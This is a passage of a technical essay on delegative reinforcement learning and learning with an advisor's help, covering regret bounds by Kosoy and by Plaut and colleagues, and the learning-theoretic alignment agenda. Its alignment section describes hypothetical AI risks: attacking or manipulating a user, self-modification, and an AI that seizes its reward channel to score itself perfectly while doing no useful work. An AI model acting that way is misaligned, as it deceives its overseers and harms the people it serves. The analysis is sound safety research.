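The site asks the advisor once and has no regret in either environment. The same holds for ten headlines and ten environments. The impossibility proof required that nothing distinguish the environments before the choice, but the advisor's choice distinguishes them perfectly. However, the advisor has to know which headline is good. An advisor who tossed a coin between A and B would not be sane for either environment.

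The robot outside the vault usually has to ask the advisor more than once, because staying out is safe whether or not the vault has power. Suppose the robot knows that its wheels grip, assigns probability 1/2 to the vault having power, and uses a threshold of 0.01. When asked in the hall, the advisor enters the vault with probability 0.1 if the vault has power and never enters if it doesn't. When it doesn't enter, the advisor heads for the porch, and the robot can come back without asking.

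If the vault has power, the advisor takes the robot inside after ten questions on average, and the robot earns 1 per step from then on. If the vault has no power, each question that leads to the porch multiplies the odds that it has power by 0.9. After 44 such questions, the probability of power falls below 0.01 and the robot discards that hypothesis. It then stays in the workshop, where it earns 0.8 per step.

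With power, there is still a 0.9^44 chance, or just under 1%, that the advisor heads for the porch 44 times in a row and the robot wrongly gives up on the vault. A lower threshold would make this error less likely but require more questions. If the threshold shrinks slowly enough as the horizon grows, the robot's normalised regret tends to 0, instead of the 0.2 it had without an advisor.

### The regret bound

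Kosoy's theorem bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses. With K actions and a constant C that is the same for every problem,

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bar R_\gamma(\pi,\mu_k)\le C\left(\eta N+\frac{\bar\tau}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\eta^2}\Big(\frac1\epsilon+K\Big)\right).$$

The new quantity τ̄ measures how much reward an error can lose when it isn't a trap, averaged over the hypotheses. It is defined using how quickly the value of a state changes with γ, and is closely related to the bias span. *More precise regret bound for DRL* relates it to how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour under an optimal policy. If the environment doesn't cycle, and its distance from that behaviour starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% per step, τ̄ is at most 20.

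Each of the four terms represents a different source of loss. The table below gives their sizes, leaving out C, for two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, τ̄ = 1, 1−γ = 10^(−8), a threshold of 0.01 and intervals of 100 steps.

| Source of loss | Term | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | ηN | 0.02 |
| Ending an interval in a worse state | τ̄/m | 0.01 |
| Following a wrong hypothesis | √((1−γ)m ln N/η) | 0.008 |
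| Delegating | (1−γ)m ln N(1/ε + K)/η² | 0.083 |

**Discarding the truth.** The true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/N. By the earlier inequality for posterior weights, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below η, which would lead the agent to discard it, is at most ηN. The proof first analyses an imaginary run in which a signal reveals the truth whenever the agent is about to discard it. In that run the agent never takes a trap action. The proof then adds a term of order ηN for the difference between the imaginary run and the real one.

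If no trap is involved, an agent that ends an interval in a worse state loses about τ̄ units of reward, or τ̄(1−γ) after normalising. About 1/((1−γ)m) intervals fit into the effective horizon, so the total loss is of order τ̄/m. Longer intervals reduce this loss because the agent changes plans less often.

**Following a wrong hypothesis.** If the agent earns less than it would have by following the true hypothesis, its rewards depend on which hypothesis is true, so it can learn from them. It can lose much in this way only while it is still very uncertain, and its total uncertainty is at most ln N, so the total loss is limited. Longer intervals increase this loss because the agent follows a wrong hypothesis for longer.

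The proof allows for the loss of an entire interval whenever the agent delegates in it. It also has to bound how often an agent delegates when it has drawn the true hypothesis. The real agent draws that hypothesis with probability at least η, so an agent certain to draw it delegates at most 1/η times as often in that interval. This adds a second factor of 1/η, on top of the one already in the expected number of delegations.

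To balance the four terms, η has to shrink as (1−γ)^(1/4) and m has to grow as (1−γ)^(−1/4). Each term is then of order (1−γ)^(1/4). Multiplying the average by N gives a bound for every hypothesis separately:

$$\bar R_\gamma(\pi,\mu_k)\le C\,N^{3/2}\Big[\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\epsilon+K\Big)(\bar\tau+1)\Big]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

The discount factor γ has to be close enough to 1 for the formula to apply and for the advisor's long-term optimal actions to be optimal at that γ.

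The number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4) in probability, with the same factor of N^(3/2), meaning that the probability of more than D delegations goes to 0 if D grows faster than (1−γ)^(−1/4). The proof doesn't bound the average number of delegations because an agent that has discarded the truth might keep delegating indefinitely.

### A hundred questions in a hundred million steps

At 1−γ = 10^(−8), the effective horizon is 100 million steps and (1−γ)^(1/4) is 0.01. Leaving all other factors aside, the agent loses about 1% of the attainable reward and asks about 100 questions. The number of hypotheses quickly makes these figures worse:

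| Hypotheses N | N^(3/2) | N^(3/2)(1−γ)^(1/4) at 1−γ = 10^(−8) | Effective horizon at which it falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.028 | 6.4 billion |
| 10 | 32 | 0.32 | 100 trillion |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10^20 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 320 | 10^26 |

Doubling the number of hypotheses, N, multiplies the required horizon by 64. The average regret already has a factor of √N, and going from the average to the worst case multiplies it by another N. A list of 100 hypotheses is too small to cover all 128 combinations of answers to seven yes-or-no questions about a building.

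The remaining factors matter less because they enter only as fourth roots. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and τ̄ = 9, they multiply the bound by about 4.2. This raises it from 0.32 to 1.3 at this horizon, so it guarantees nothing even if C is 1. A quasi-trap that takes 10,000 steps to leave under every hypothesis would multiply the bound by about 10, whereas the corresponding diameter would multiply UCRL2's bound by 10,000.

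Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the numbers of states and actions, but leaves them to future work.

### Infinitely many hypotheses

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, had already proved the (1−γ)^(1/4) rate in a less explicit form and extended the result to countably infinite lists of hypotheses. The idea is to start with a short list and add the next hypothesis only when γ is close enough to 1 for the bound on the longer list to be small. Every hypothesis is eventually added, so regret goes to 0 under each of them, though no longer at a common rate.

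The class of environments paired with sane advisors is therefore learnable, and a Bayes-optimal agent also learns it if its prior gives every pair positive weight. Such an agent needs no separate rule for when to delegate, because it chooses delegation like any other action.

One step of the proof discards states that the agent can't reach from its starting state. It keeps every state the agent can reach, including hell, even if the agent can't get back. This step therefore doesn't limit the result to ergodic MDPs (roughly, those in which the agent can always get from any state to any other), although a commenter on the 2017 post suspected that the result covers only those.

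### Errors too small to be traps

Kosoy believed the result would extend far beyond finite MDPs, but not to arbitrary environments. She later constructed a counterexample with three actions, a, b and c.

The agent gets no reward until it takes action c, which means "commit". If it first commits at step n, it gets rewards from step n to step 2n and nothing afterwards. In one environment, the frequency of these rewards is the share of the agent's first n actions that were a, and in the other it is the share that were b. The agent's later actions have no effect.

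At γ = 0.99, the best policy for the first environment takes action a for about 69 steps and then commits, which gives a normalised reward of about 0.25. The best policy for the second environment does the same with action b.

Now suppose the advisor knows when to commit, but tosses a coin between a and b until then. A single wrong choice loses less than one unit of reward, so it isn't a trap in any reasonable sense, and the advisor takes the best action half the time. The advisor therefore meets the spirit of both conditions for sanity. But its actions before step 69 don't help the agent tell the two environments apart, because it tosses the same coin in both and wouldn't commit before then in either. Rewards don't help either, because the agent gets none before it commits.

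By step 69, the agent has lost most of its chance to build up the right count. If it has taken a every time and then learns that b was right, the best it can do is switch to b and commit at about step 140, for a normalised reward of about 0.09. No matter how it divides its first 69 steps between a and b, its normalised regret is at least 0.078 in one of the two environments. The best time to commit gets later in proportion to the effective horizon, so this bound doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1, and the pair isn't learnable even with the advisor.

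A finite MDP can't reproduce this example at every horizon, because its state would have to record the counts of a and b, which grow without limit as the horizon does. In a fixed finite MDP, the agent can recover from any error that isn't a trap with only a bounded loss. In this example, each error is tiny, but the errors add up and the agent can't correct them later. One remedy would be to forbid the advisor from causing even small losses in the far future, but Kosoy thought this might demand too much.

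### An advisor who also knows the reward

In an earlier version of the theory, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent never sees its rewards. The advisor knows the environment and the reward, and the agent has to infer from the advisor's choices what is worth doing as well as what is safe.

This requires a stronger assumption about the advisor. An action's loss is the normalised value that the advisor gives up by taking it. The advisor's probability of taking an action must be at most e^(−β × loss) times the probability of its most likely action, where β measures how rational the advisor is. An optimal action therefore has to be the most likely one, whereas a sane advisor is allowed to take one only rarely. β also has to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the effective horizon.

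Such an advisor can be careless about small losses. With t = 1,000,000 and β = 100,000, an action that wastes one step may be about 90% as likely as the best action. A trap that destroys half the value is at most e^(−50,000) times as likely as the best action. The advisor might still fall into a trap, but the probability approaches zero as the horizon grows.

Suppose one of three actions is a trap, another wastes a step and the third gives a reward of 1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It delegates to the advisor for a while, then repeats the advisor's most frequent choice forever. A sane advisor might waste steps most of the time, in which case an agent that couldn't see its rewards would copy the wasteful action.

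A commenter on the post explains that the exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. The agent acts alone only if its expected loss is below about 1/(βt^(1/3)). Over t steps, the losses from acting alone add up to about t^(2/3)/β. The agent also delegates about t^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β each time, for the same total. The total goes to 0 only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

If β grows in proportion to t, normalised regret is of order t^(−1/3), compared with t^(−1/4) for a sane advisor. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.002 and 0.01 at an effective horizon of 100 million.

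The stronger assumption also lets the theorem cover general environments, including the counting example. The advisor can no longer be a fair coin, because it has to favour the right action. With the same t and β as before, it would initially choose the right action, a or b, at least 50.9% of the time. After 50,000 questions, it would almost certainly have chosen the right action more often than the wrong one, long before the best time to commit, at about step 690,000.

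### What the advisor has to know

With either kind of advisor, someone must already know how to avoid the traps. A sane advisor must never make a fatal mistake. If a person took a trap action once in 10,000 decisions on average, the chance of at least one trap action in 1,800 answers would be about 16%.

The advisor may also be uncertain about the environment. For the inverse version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the agent then approaches the highest expected reward under the advisor's beliefs, provided that those beliefs are well calibrated under the agent's prior. The agent can still fall into a trap if the advisor's beliefs are wrong, but no policy based on the advisor's knowledge could do better on average.

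Kosoy called the sane advisor unrealistic for humans, and particularly unsuitable for the use that interested her most, an AI that prevents catastrophes people can't prevent themselves. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute that supported her work, mentions a variant with weaker assumptions in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes its advisor couldn't mitigate alone.

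## Matching an advisor with ever fewer questions

Kosoy's agent has to do about as well as the best policy for its environment, so its advisor must never take a trap action and must sometimes act optimally. An agent that only has to match its advisor can learn from a much wider range of people. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets this easier target, but requires both the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of decisions on which it asks for help to go to 0.

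### Multiplying the chances of survival

In each round, the agent sees an input x, such as the steepness of a ramp, and picks an action y, such as driving up the ramp or taking a detour. Let μ_t(x, y) be the probability that this action causes no catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of these probabilities. If π^m is the advisor's policy, the agent's regret is the advisor's product minus its own, on the same inputs:

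$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Small risks matter much more in a product than in an average. An agent that survives each round with probability 0.999 has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

Sublinear regret is therefore too weak a goal here. Suppose an agent makes √T mistakes in T rounds, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the advisor is perfectly safe. Over 10,000 rounds, the average risk is 0.0001 per round, and the agent survives with probability 0.37. Over a million rounds, the average risk falls to 0.00001 per round, but the agent survives with probability of only about 0.00004. Plaut and colleagues therefore require R_T itself, rather than R_T/T, to go to 0.

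The agent never observes μ. For example, a driver who gets up a steep ramp learns that the car didn't tip over, but not how likely it was to tip. The agent learns only from the advisor's actions when it asks for help.

This measure isn't very informative if the advisor is likely to cause a catastrophe. If the advisor survives with probability 0.001, R_T can't exceed 0.001, whatever the agent does. In their conference slides for the same paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) subtract the logarithms of the two products instead. If the advisor's chance of surviving is 0.001 and the agent's is 0.0001, the plain difference is 0.0009, but the difference in logarithms is 2.3.

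### Learning from similar situations

An agent that never sees the same input twice can't simply repeat the advisor's past answers. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that an answer for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. Inputs are lists of n numbers, and for some constant L, every pair of inputs x and x′ satisfies

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

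Suppose the advisor drives a car up ramps of less than 20 degrees and otherwise takes a detour. If the chance of tipping over rises gradually above 20 degrees, an agent at a 20.1-degree ramp takes only a small risk by copying what the advisor does at 19.9 degrees. If every ramp above 20 degrees is certain to tip the car over, the assumption fails for every L.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the advisor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is generally impossible even in otherwise favourable settings. Their agent can handle an action that is certain to be fatal in some situations, but only if those situations are far enough from the ones where the same action is safe.

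The condition only has to hold for some way of describing the agent's situation in numbers, and those numbers need not be physical measurements. The agent doesn't have to know L.

### Why local generalisation is not enough

Even with local generalisation, an agent that asks its advisor about a vanishing share of inputs can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the advisor would avoid. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the agent can't infer which one from the other sections. The other is safe at the section's edges but slightly risky in the middle.

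Suppose there are a million rounds with random inputs, 32,000 sections and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 31,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has a risk of at most one in 64,000, and half that on average. With about 484,000 wrong guesses, the agent has only about a 2% chance of surviving, while the advisor is certain to survive.

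The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. With few sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million sections, the risks would be so small that even an agent guessing wrong every time would have at least a 60% chance of survival.

As T grows, the worst-case regret goes to 1 for every algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance. To avoid this, the agent needs some knowledge of what kind of policy the advisor follows.

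### When the advisor's policy is simple enough to learn

The agent therefore starts with a class of policies that includes the advisor's. Two standard measures describe how hard such a class is to learn when there are two actions.

The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. Suppose the class consists of all rules of the form "drive if the ramp is less steep than c, otherwise take a detour". For one ramp, some rule outputs "drive" and another outputs "detour". For two ramps, no rule outputs "drive" for the steeper one and "detour" for the gentler one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the impossibility proof, the safe actions vary freely between sections, so the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

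The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any deterministic learner. The adversary chooses each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers, but at least one policy in the class must be consistent with all its corrections. With 1,023 possible slopes, the adversary can force ten mistakes by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time and declaring the learner wrong. If slopes can take any value in a continuous range, the adversary can keep forcing mistakes indefinitely, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

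A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for the positive result. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are *σ-smooth*, meaning that the adversary can choose only a probability distribution for each input and can't give any set of inputs more than 1/σ times its uniform probability. If σ is 0.1, a range that covers 1% of all slopes can get a probability of at most 10%. The adversary then can't keep aiming at an ever narrower range around the cutoff.

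Theorists already use these two conditions to prove sublinear regret in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues show that the same conditions are enough to avoid catastrophe if the agent has an advisor and local generalisation holds.

### When the agent asks for help

Their algorithm combines random questions with questions about unfamiliar inputs:

1. The agent replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives them equal weights.
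2. In each round, it asks the advisor with a small probability p. It then lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer, relative to those that agree. This is a version of Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm.
3. If it didn't ask, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks up the action that this policy proposes.
4. It finds the nearest recorded input for which the advisor chose that same action. If this input is farther away than a fixed radius, the agent asks for help and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

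Suppose the agent meets a ramp of 12 degrees and the policy it has drawn proposes driving. If the advisor has driven up a ramp of 11.99 degrees, the agent may be willing to drive. A recorded detour at 12.01 degrees doesn't count, because it isn't evidence that driving is safe.

Hedge limits how often the agent disagrees with the advisor, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each disagreement can add. With one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the algorithm uses p = 0.1 and a radius of 0.0001. It makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the class. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001L, so the total extra risk is at most about 0.01L.

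In general, for a class of dimension d, the expected regret and number of questions are at most of order

$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\ln T\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac d\sigma\ln T+D^n\Big),$$

where D is the largest distance between two observed inputs. With a finite Littlestone dimension, σ plays no part.

The rates get much worse when it takes more numbers to describe an input. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

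| Numbers per input, n | Extra risk of catastrophe, T = 1,000,000 | Share of rounds with a question, T = 1,000,000 | Rounds before that share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10^20 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10^84 |

Even the first row is optimistic, because ln T is about 14 at a million rounds.

A second algorithm has a much better bound, with explicit constants, when each input is a single number and the advisor's action changes at most K times along the line. For any c between 1/2 and 1, the agent asks at most (D+4)T^c questions and has an extra risk of at most 2LKT^(1−2c). With a single cutoff, L = 1, D = 1 and c = 3/4, the bounds are about 158,000 questions in a million rounds and an extra risk of 0.2%. Setting c to 0.6 lowers the bound on questions to about 20,000 but raises the bound on extra risk to 13%. This result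 needs no smoothness assumption, although a class of cutoffs on a continuous range has an infinite Littlestone dimension.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A car that never moves avoids crashes but is useless. In 2025, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell extended the result to reward in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026 under the title *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, with Hanlin Zhu as a fourth author.

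In the new setting, the inputs are the states of an MDP, so the agent's actions affect what it meets next. The comparator is the advisor, who acts alone for T steps from the same starting state. Let u_t be the advisor's state at step t and s_t the agent's, and let g(s) be the reward for taking the advisor's action in state s. The regret is

$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[g(u_t)-r(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

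The proof splits this in two by asking what reward the advisor's action would have earned in the agent's state:

$$R_T=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[g(u_t)-g(s_t)\big]}_{\text{state-based regret}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[g(s_t)-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{action-based regret}}.$$

Action-based regret is a form of external regret, and state-based regret also counts the damage that external regret leaves out. If the news site opens with B in A-good when its advisor would have opened with A, the site's action-based regret is 1 and its state-based regret is T−1.

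Plaut and colleagues bound both parts with the additive form of the earlier catastrophe guarantee. For a given payoff function, take the expected value of the sum of the advisor's payoffs minus the sum of the agent's, both measured in the agent's states. Let ε_T be the largest such value over all payoff functions that satisfy local generalisation. The earlier algorithm makes ε_T go to 0. Because the algorithm never observes payoffs, a single run satisfies the bound for all these functions at once, so Plaut and colleagues can use any of them in the proof.

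For the action-based part, it uses the reward itself as the payoff, which bounds this part by ε_T.

For the state-based part, it uses the probability that the next state lies in some set X, which can differ from step to step. This works if similar states have similar transition probabilities when the agent takes the advisor's action. The agent and the advisor start in the same state, and the guarantee ensures that at every step, the advisor's probability of being in any given set of states exceeds the agent's by at most ε_T. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most ε_T per step by being in worse states, or Tε_T over T steps.

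Adding the two parts gives

$$R_T\le (T+1)\,\varepsilon_T.$$

The full argument starts with an ordinary online learning method, which limits the number of mistakes. The familiarity check turns this into a limit on total risk, and the last step turns that into a limit on lost reward. Regret is then at most of order (dL/σ)T^(2n/(2n+1)) ln T, with the same number of questions as before. Dividing by T gives the rates in the table's second column, now as normalised regret.

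An algorithm that satisfies the catastrophe guarantee has to do nearly as well as the advisor under every suitable payoff function, including the reward, which the agent doesn't need to observe. The theorem doesn't imply that every safe policy earns a high reward, since an agent could be safe by standing still.

### A guarantee only as good as the advisor

If the advisor in the two-headline bandit always shows B, an agent that also always shows B has no regret against the advisor but gets 0.2 fewer clicks per visitor than the best policy. Kosoy's agent can learn to show A instead, even from an advisor who picks the headline by tossing a coin.

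The robot outside the vault faces the same limitation. If its advisor never leaves the hall, the robot can earn 0.5 per step forever and still satisfy the theorem. If the advisor would enter the vault without knowing whether it has power, the theorem allows the robot to do the same. Plaut and colleagues define regret in a way that allows for suboptimal advisors, but they argue that high-stakes applications should have an advisor who is almost always safe. If no such advisor exists, they suggest it may be better to avoid the application.

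The result can be useful even if the advisor would eventually cause a catastrophe. Because the theorem gives rates, it can still bound how much sooner the agent is likely to cause one than the advisor would.

### Is this the first guarantee of its kind?

In the 2025 version, Plaut and colleagues claim the first no-regret guarantee for general MDPs, including those with traps. They discuss two earlier papers that combine outside help with regret bounds on reward.

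They object that Kosoy's bound describes how regret depends on the discount factor, and doesn't imply that average regret per step goes to 0 as time passes. This is correct for a single agent with a fixed discount factor. The agent has some chance of wrongly discarding the true hypothesis, and if that leads it into a trap, its average regret never goes to 0.

But Kosoy's guarantee is for a tuned family of policies, not an anytime policy, so the chance of such an error shrinks as the horizon grows. The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues is also for a tuned family, because their algorithm takes the horizon T as an input and uses it to set both the radius and the probability of a random question.

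In a finite MDP, Kosoy's bound implies sublinear regret over a finite horizon. Let γ = 1 − 1/T, and let R_t be the tuned agent's regret over its first t steps against a policy that is optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1. No policy can beat that comparator by more than some constant over any number of steps, so R_t never falls below a fixed negative constant. Now suppose R_T is cT. Regret changes by at most 1 per step, so it stays above cT/2 for the next cT/2 steps. Those steps alone contribute about c²/18 to the normalised discounted regret, so if the discounted regret goes to 0, c must too. Kosoy's rate of (1−γ)^(1/4) becomes at worst T^(−1/8) for normalised regret over T steps.

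Neither guarantee carries over easily to an anytime agent. If Plaut and colleagues' agent restarts its algorithm with a doubled horizon each time, then with one-dimensional inputs and ignoring logarithmic factors, the risk bound for each run is about 0.79 times the previous one, so the bounds add up to about five times the first. The total extra risk stays bounded but doesn't go to 0, and in an MDP with a trap, a fixed extra risk of falling into it leads to linear regret.

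Plaut and colleagues have a stronger claim to novelty for MDPs with infinitely many states. Kosoy's 2019 theorem covers a finite list of MDPs with finitely many states, and her agent has to update probabilities over that list, which is hard when the list is long. Plaut and colleagues require only the number of actions to be finite, but their agent must know in advance a learnable class that contains the advisor's policy.

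Their algorithm isn't easy to compute either, because its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of policies on its finite list. For a VC dimension of 10 and the settings used above for a million rounds, the bound on that list's length is about 10^56.

The second earlier paper is *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, by Maillard, Mann, Ortner and Mannor (2019). Their learner can choose a policy and request a *rollout*, a record of what happens when somebody follows it. In the heaven and hell example, a rollout of "open with B" would show the learner where B leads before it has to choose. For a large class of MDPs with traps, they report a form of regret of order √T, using rollouts that total only about log T transitions.

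Plaut and colleagues reply that the regret bound becomes linear in the worst case, because it depends on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an action can be. They make the same point about the number of rollouts in their earlier paper. Their own bounds have no such parameter, but local generalisation limits how quickly an action can become dangerous, and that limit, L, appears in their regret bound. If the risk rises a thousand times faster beyond the advisor's cutoff, their regret bound is a thousand times larger.

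### When nobody answers

The theorem assumes that the agent observes its complete state and measures distances between states perfectly. In practice, this would require a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The advisor must also be available whenever the agent asks.

Liaw and Plaut's agent, which can abstain from acting, doesn't need an advisor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as a person may become more careful with food after serious food poisoning.

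*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies an agent that learns from an expert's demonstrations in one environment and then acts in another, where the same actions may have different effects. The agent can stop when it reaches an unfamiliar state. One method trains a separate predictor of the expert's action for each of H steps, along with a rule for when to trust it. Regret counts only losses until the agent stops, and an undetected mistake causes a loss of at most C. To keep expected regret below ε with a class of M policies, the method needs about H²C² ln M/ε² demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the same number of unlabelled examples, on average half of them from the new environment. With H = 10, C = 100, ln M = 10 and ε = 1, that is ten million of each, and doubling C would quadruple both numbers.

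Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, study when an agent that labels data should pay for an expert's answer and when it should guess without feedback. The trade-off over when to ask is similar, but a wrong label doesn't change the inputs the agent sees later.

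## Consequences for learning-theoretic alignment

An advisor's knowledge matters most when the learner is an AI system powerful enough to do irreparable damage. Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, is about such systems.

### Proving alignment from stated assumptions

The agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. A researcher could then model an AI, its user and their environment, and prove that the AI pursues the user's goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this to cryptography. A provably secure protocol still fails if somebody uses their birthday as the password, but the proof reduces the problem to checking whether its assumptions hold.

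Kosoy doubts that experiments alone can give enough confidence. Without a theory, it is hard to know whether a result will carry over to a larger system or a new domain. She also wrote in 2018 that humanity might get only one attempt. If so, the most important evidence would arrive too late, and the researchers would themselves face a trap.

A regret bound is a natural candidate for the theorem. If the reward measures what the user wants, a proof that regret is small also proves that the AI serves the user nearly as well as possible. Kosoy wants regret to be small in each environment as well as on average. Suppose an AI starts with 100 equally likely hypotheses about what its user values. An average regret of 0.01 is compatible with serving 99 of these possible users perfectly and the last one not at all, so it doesn't guarantee that the AI serves its actual user well. In Kosoy's terms, an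 agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so a theory of what an AI can learn about human values has to include a guarantee for each possibility.

### AI risks as traps

Kosoy puts traps at the heart of AI risk. She gives three examples:

- The AI attacks its user.
- Something corrupts the channel that carries the AI's observations or rewards.
- The AI modifies itself in a harmful way.

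Killing the user, manipulating the user and rewriting the AI's own goals are hard to reverse because they damage whatever would have made a repair possible. A dead or manipulated user can't correct the AI, and an AI with new goals has no reason to restore the old ones.

An agent also can't learn about its own destruction by trial and error, since it wouldn't survive to use what it learned. Kosoy models destruction and self-modification as moves into an inescapable state, where the reward is the expected value of the world continuing without the original agent. That reward can be high, for example when an AI shuts down after finishing its work and leaves a very good world behind.

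The classification fits sudden damage better than gradual damage. If each conversation shifts a user's values slightly, perhaps no single conversation is a trap, but a thousand may together do the same damage as one attack. Kosoy has proposed treating corruption as a matter of degree to cover such cases.

### A corrupted reward channel

Suppose an AI orders supplies for a clinic. Each day the manager types in a score between 0 and 1 for how useful the AI has been, and the AI receives the score as its reward. The best it can do by honest work is 0.6 per day. If it takes control of the channel, it can give itself a score of 1 every day and do nothing for the clinic. Over 1,000 days:

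| Policy | Reward received | Value to the clinic | Regret in received reward | Regret in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 600 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Takes over the channel on day 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

A regret bound on received reward would therefore favour the takeover. For the bound to guarantee alignment, it must measure regret by value to the clinic, which the AI can observe only through the channel.

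Now suppose the AI's objective is value to the clinic, and it must install one of two software updates, A or B, before it starts. In one environment, A is harmless and B permanently corrupts the channel. In the other, the effects are reversed. A corrupted channel shows plausible but false scores, so the AI orders the wrong supplies and is worth nothing to the clinic. As in heaven and hell, the regrets in the two environments sum to the total value at stake, which here is 600 over 1,000 days, so at least one is 300 or more.

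If the AI can also keep the old software and earn 0.5 per day, it can reduce its regret to 100 in both environments, but its regret still grows linearly with the number of days.

This case is worse than heaven and hell in one respect, because the AI can never detect its mistake. A news site in hell gets evidence from its first visitor that it chose wrongly, but the clinic's AI gets plausible scores either way, so it can't warn anyone.

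### What the guarantee is for

Kosoy distinguishes three reasons for wanting a guarantee in each environment, and proposes a different substitute for each.

The first is to certify that an AI is safe. The proposed substitute is a *subjective regret bound*, which judges the AI by the user's beliefs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the same standard and calls an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility under those beliefs. The AI may see more evidence than the user, and if it starts from the user's beliefs, it should then make better decisions by the user's own standards.

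This seems the right comparison for a user deciding whether to switch on an AI, because she has only her own beliefs to go on. But it is a weak guarantee of safety. Suppose the clinic is worth 0.5 per day as it stands, and a plan would raise this to 0.6 unless it ruins the clinic for good. The user puts the risk of ruin at 1%, so she values the plan at 0.594, and an AI with no subjective regret carries it out. If the risk is really 30%, the plan is worth only 0.42, which is less than the clinic is worth without it.

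The AI also has to start with beliefs close enough to the user's. If the user gives A-good a probability of 0.6 and the AI gives it 0.4, the AI opens with headline B and loses 0.2 by the user's estimate. In a learnable class, evidence would make this difference in beliefs harmless in the long run. Kosoy accepts that the difference matters when there are traps, though "perhaps not critically", and has not proved how much it matters.

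The second reason is to explain why intelligence succeeds in the real world. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents satisfy some guarantee across environments. Her substitute is a safe *baseline policy* from which the agent gradually improves. An individual gets a baseline from other people, and humanity got part of its baseline from inborn instincts. Both depend on the physical fact that random actions seldom cause global, irreversible damage.

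An AI's baseline would come from imitating people. To do better than them, it could use *quantilization*, which means choosing at random among the best fraction of the actions a person might take. In an example of a related 2021 proposal by Kosoy, the AI draws five plans for the next hour from its model of the user's behaviour and carries out the one it expects to turn out best. If a plan drawn this way has at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the AI's choice has at most a 5% chance, because it can be catastrophic only if at least one of the five plans is.

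This limits the damage from a badly mistaken AI, but the limit weakens with repetition. If the user has a 0.01% risk of causing a catastrophe every hour, she has about a 10% chance of causing one in 1,000 hours. The AI's hourly risk could be 0.05%, which gives about a 39% chance over the same period. The method also limits what the AI can achieve. A plan that a person would produce once in a million hours has at most a five-in-a-million chance of being among the five samples.

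The baseline explains success only if the first baseline was safe, and that safety itself needs an explanation. Kosoy's explanation is that a single person or small group can hardly do irreversible damage to all of humanity, but this may not hold for a powerful AI. She said in 2018 that this explanation does not bode well for surviving AI risk, although she later called the remark very speculative.

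The third reason is to measure how much data an agent needs. Kosoy's substitute here is to redivide the prior so that whatever the agent can't safely learn is treated as randomness in the environment. The clinic could then estimate how many days the AI needs to learn which supplies run out fastest, but the AI would still have a 50% chance of being useless.

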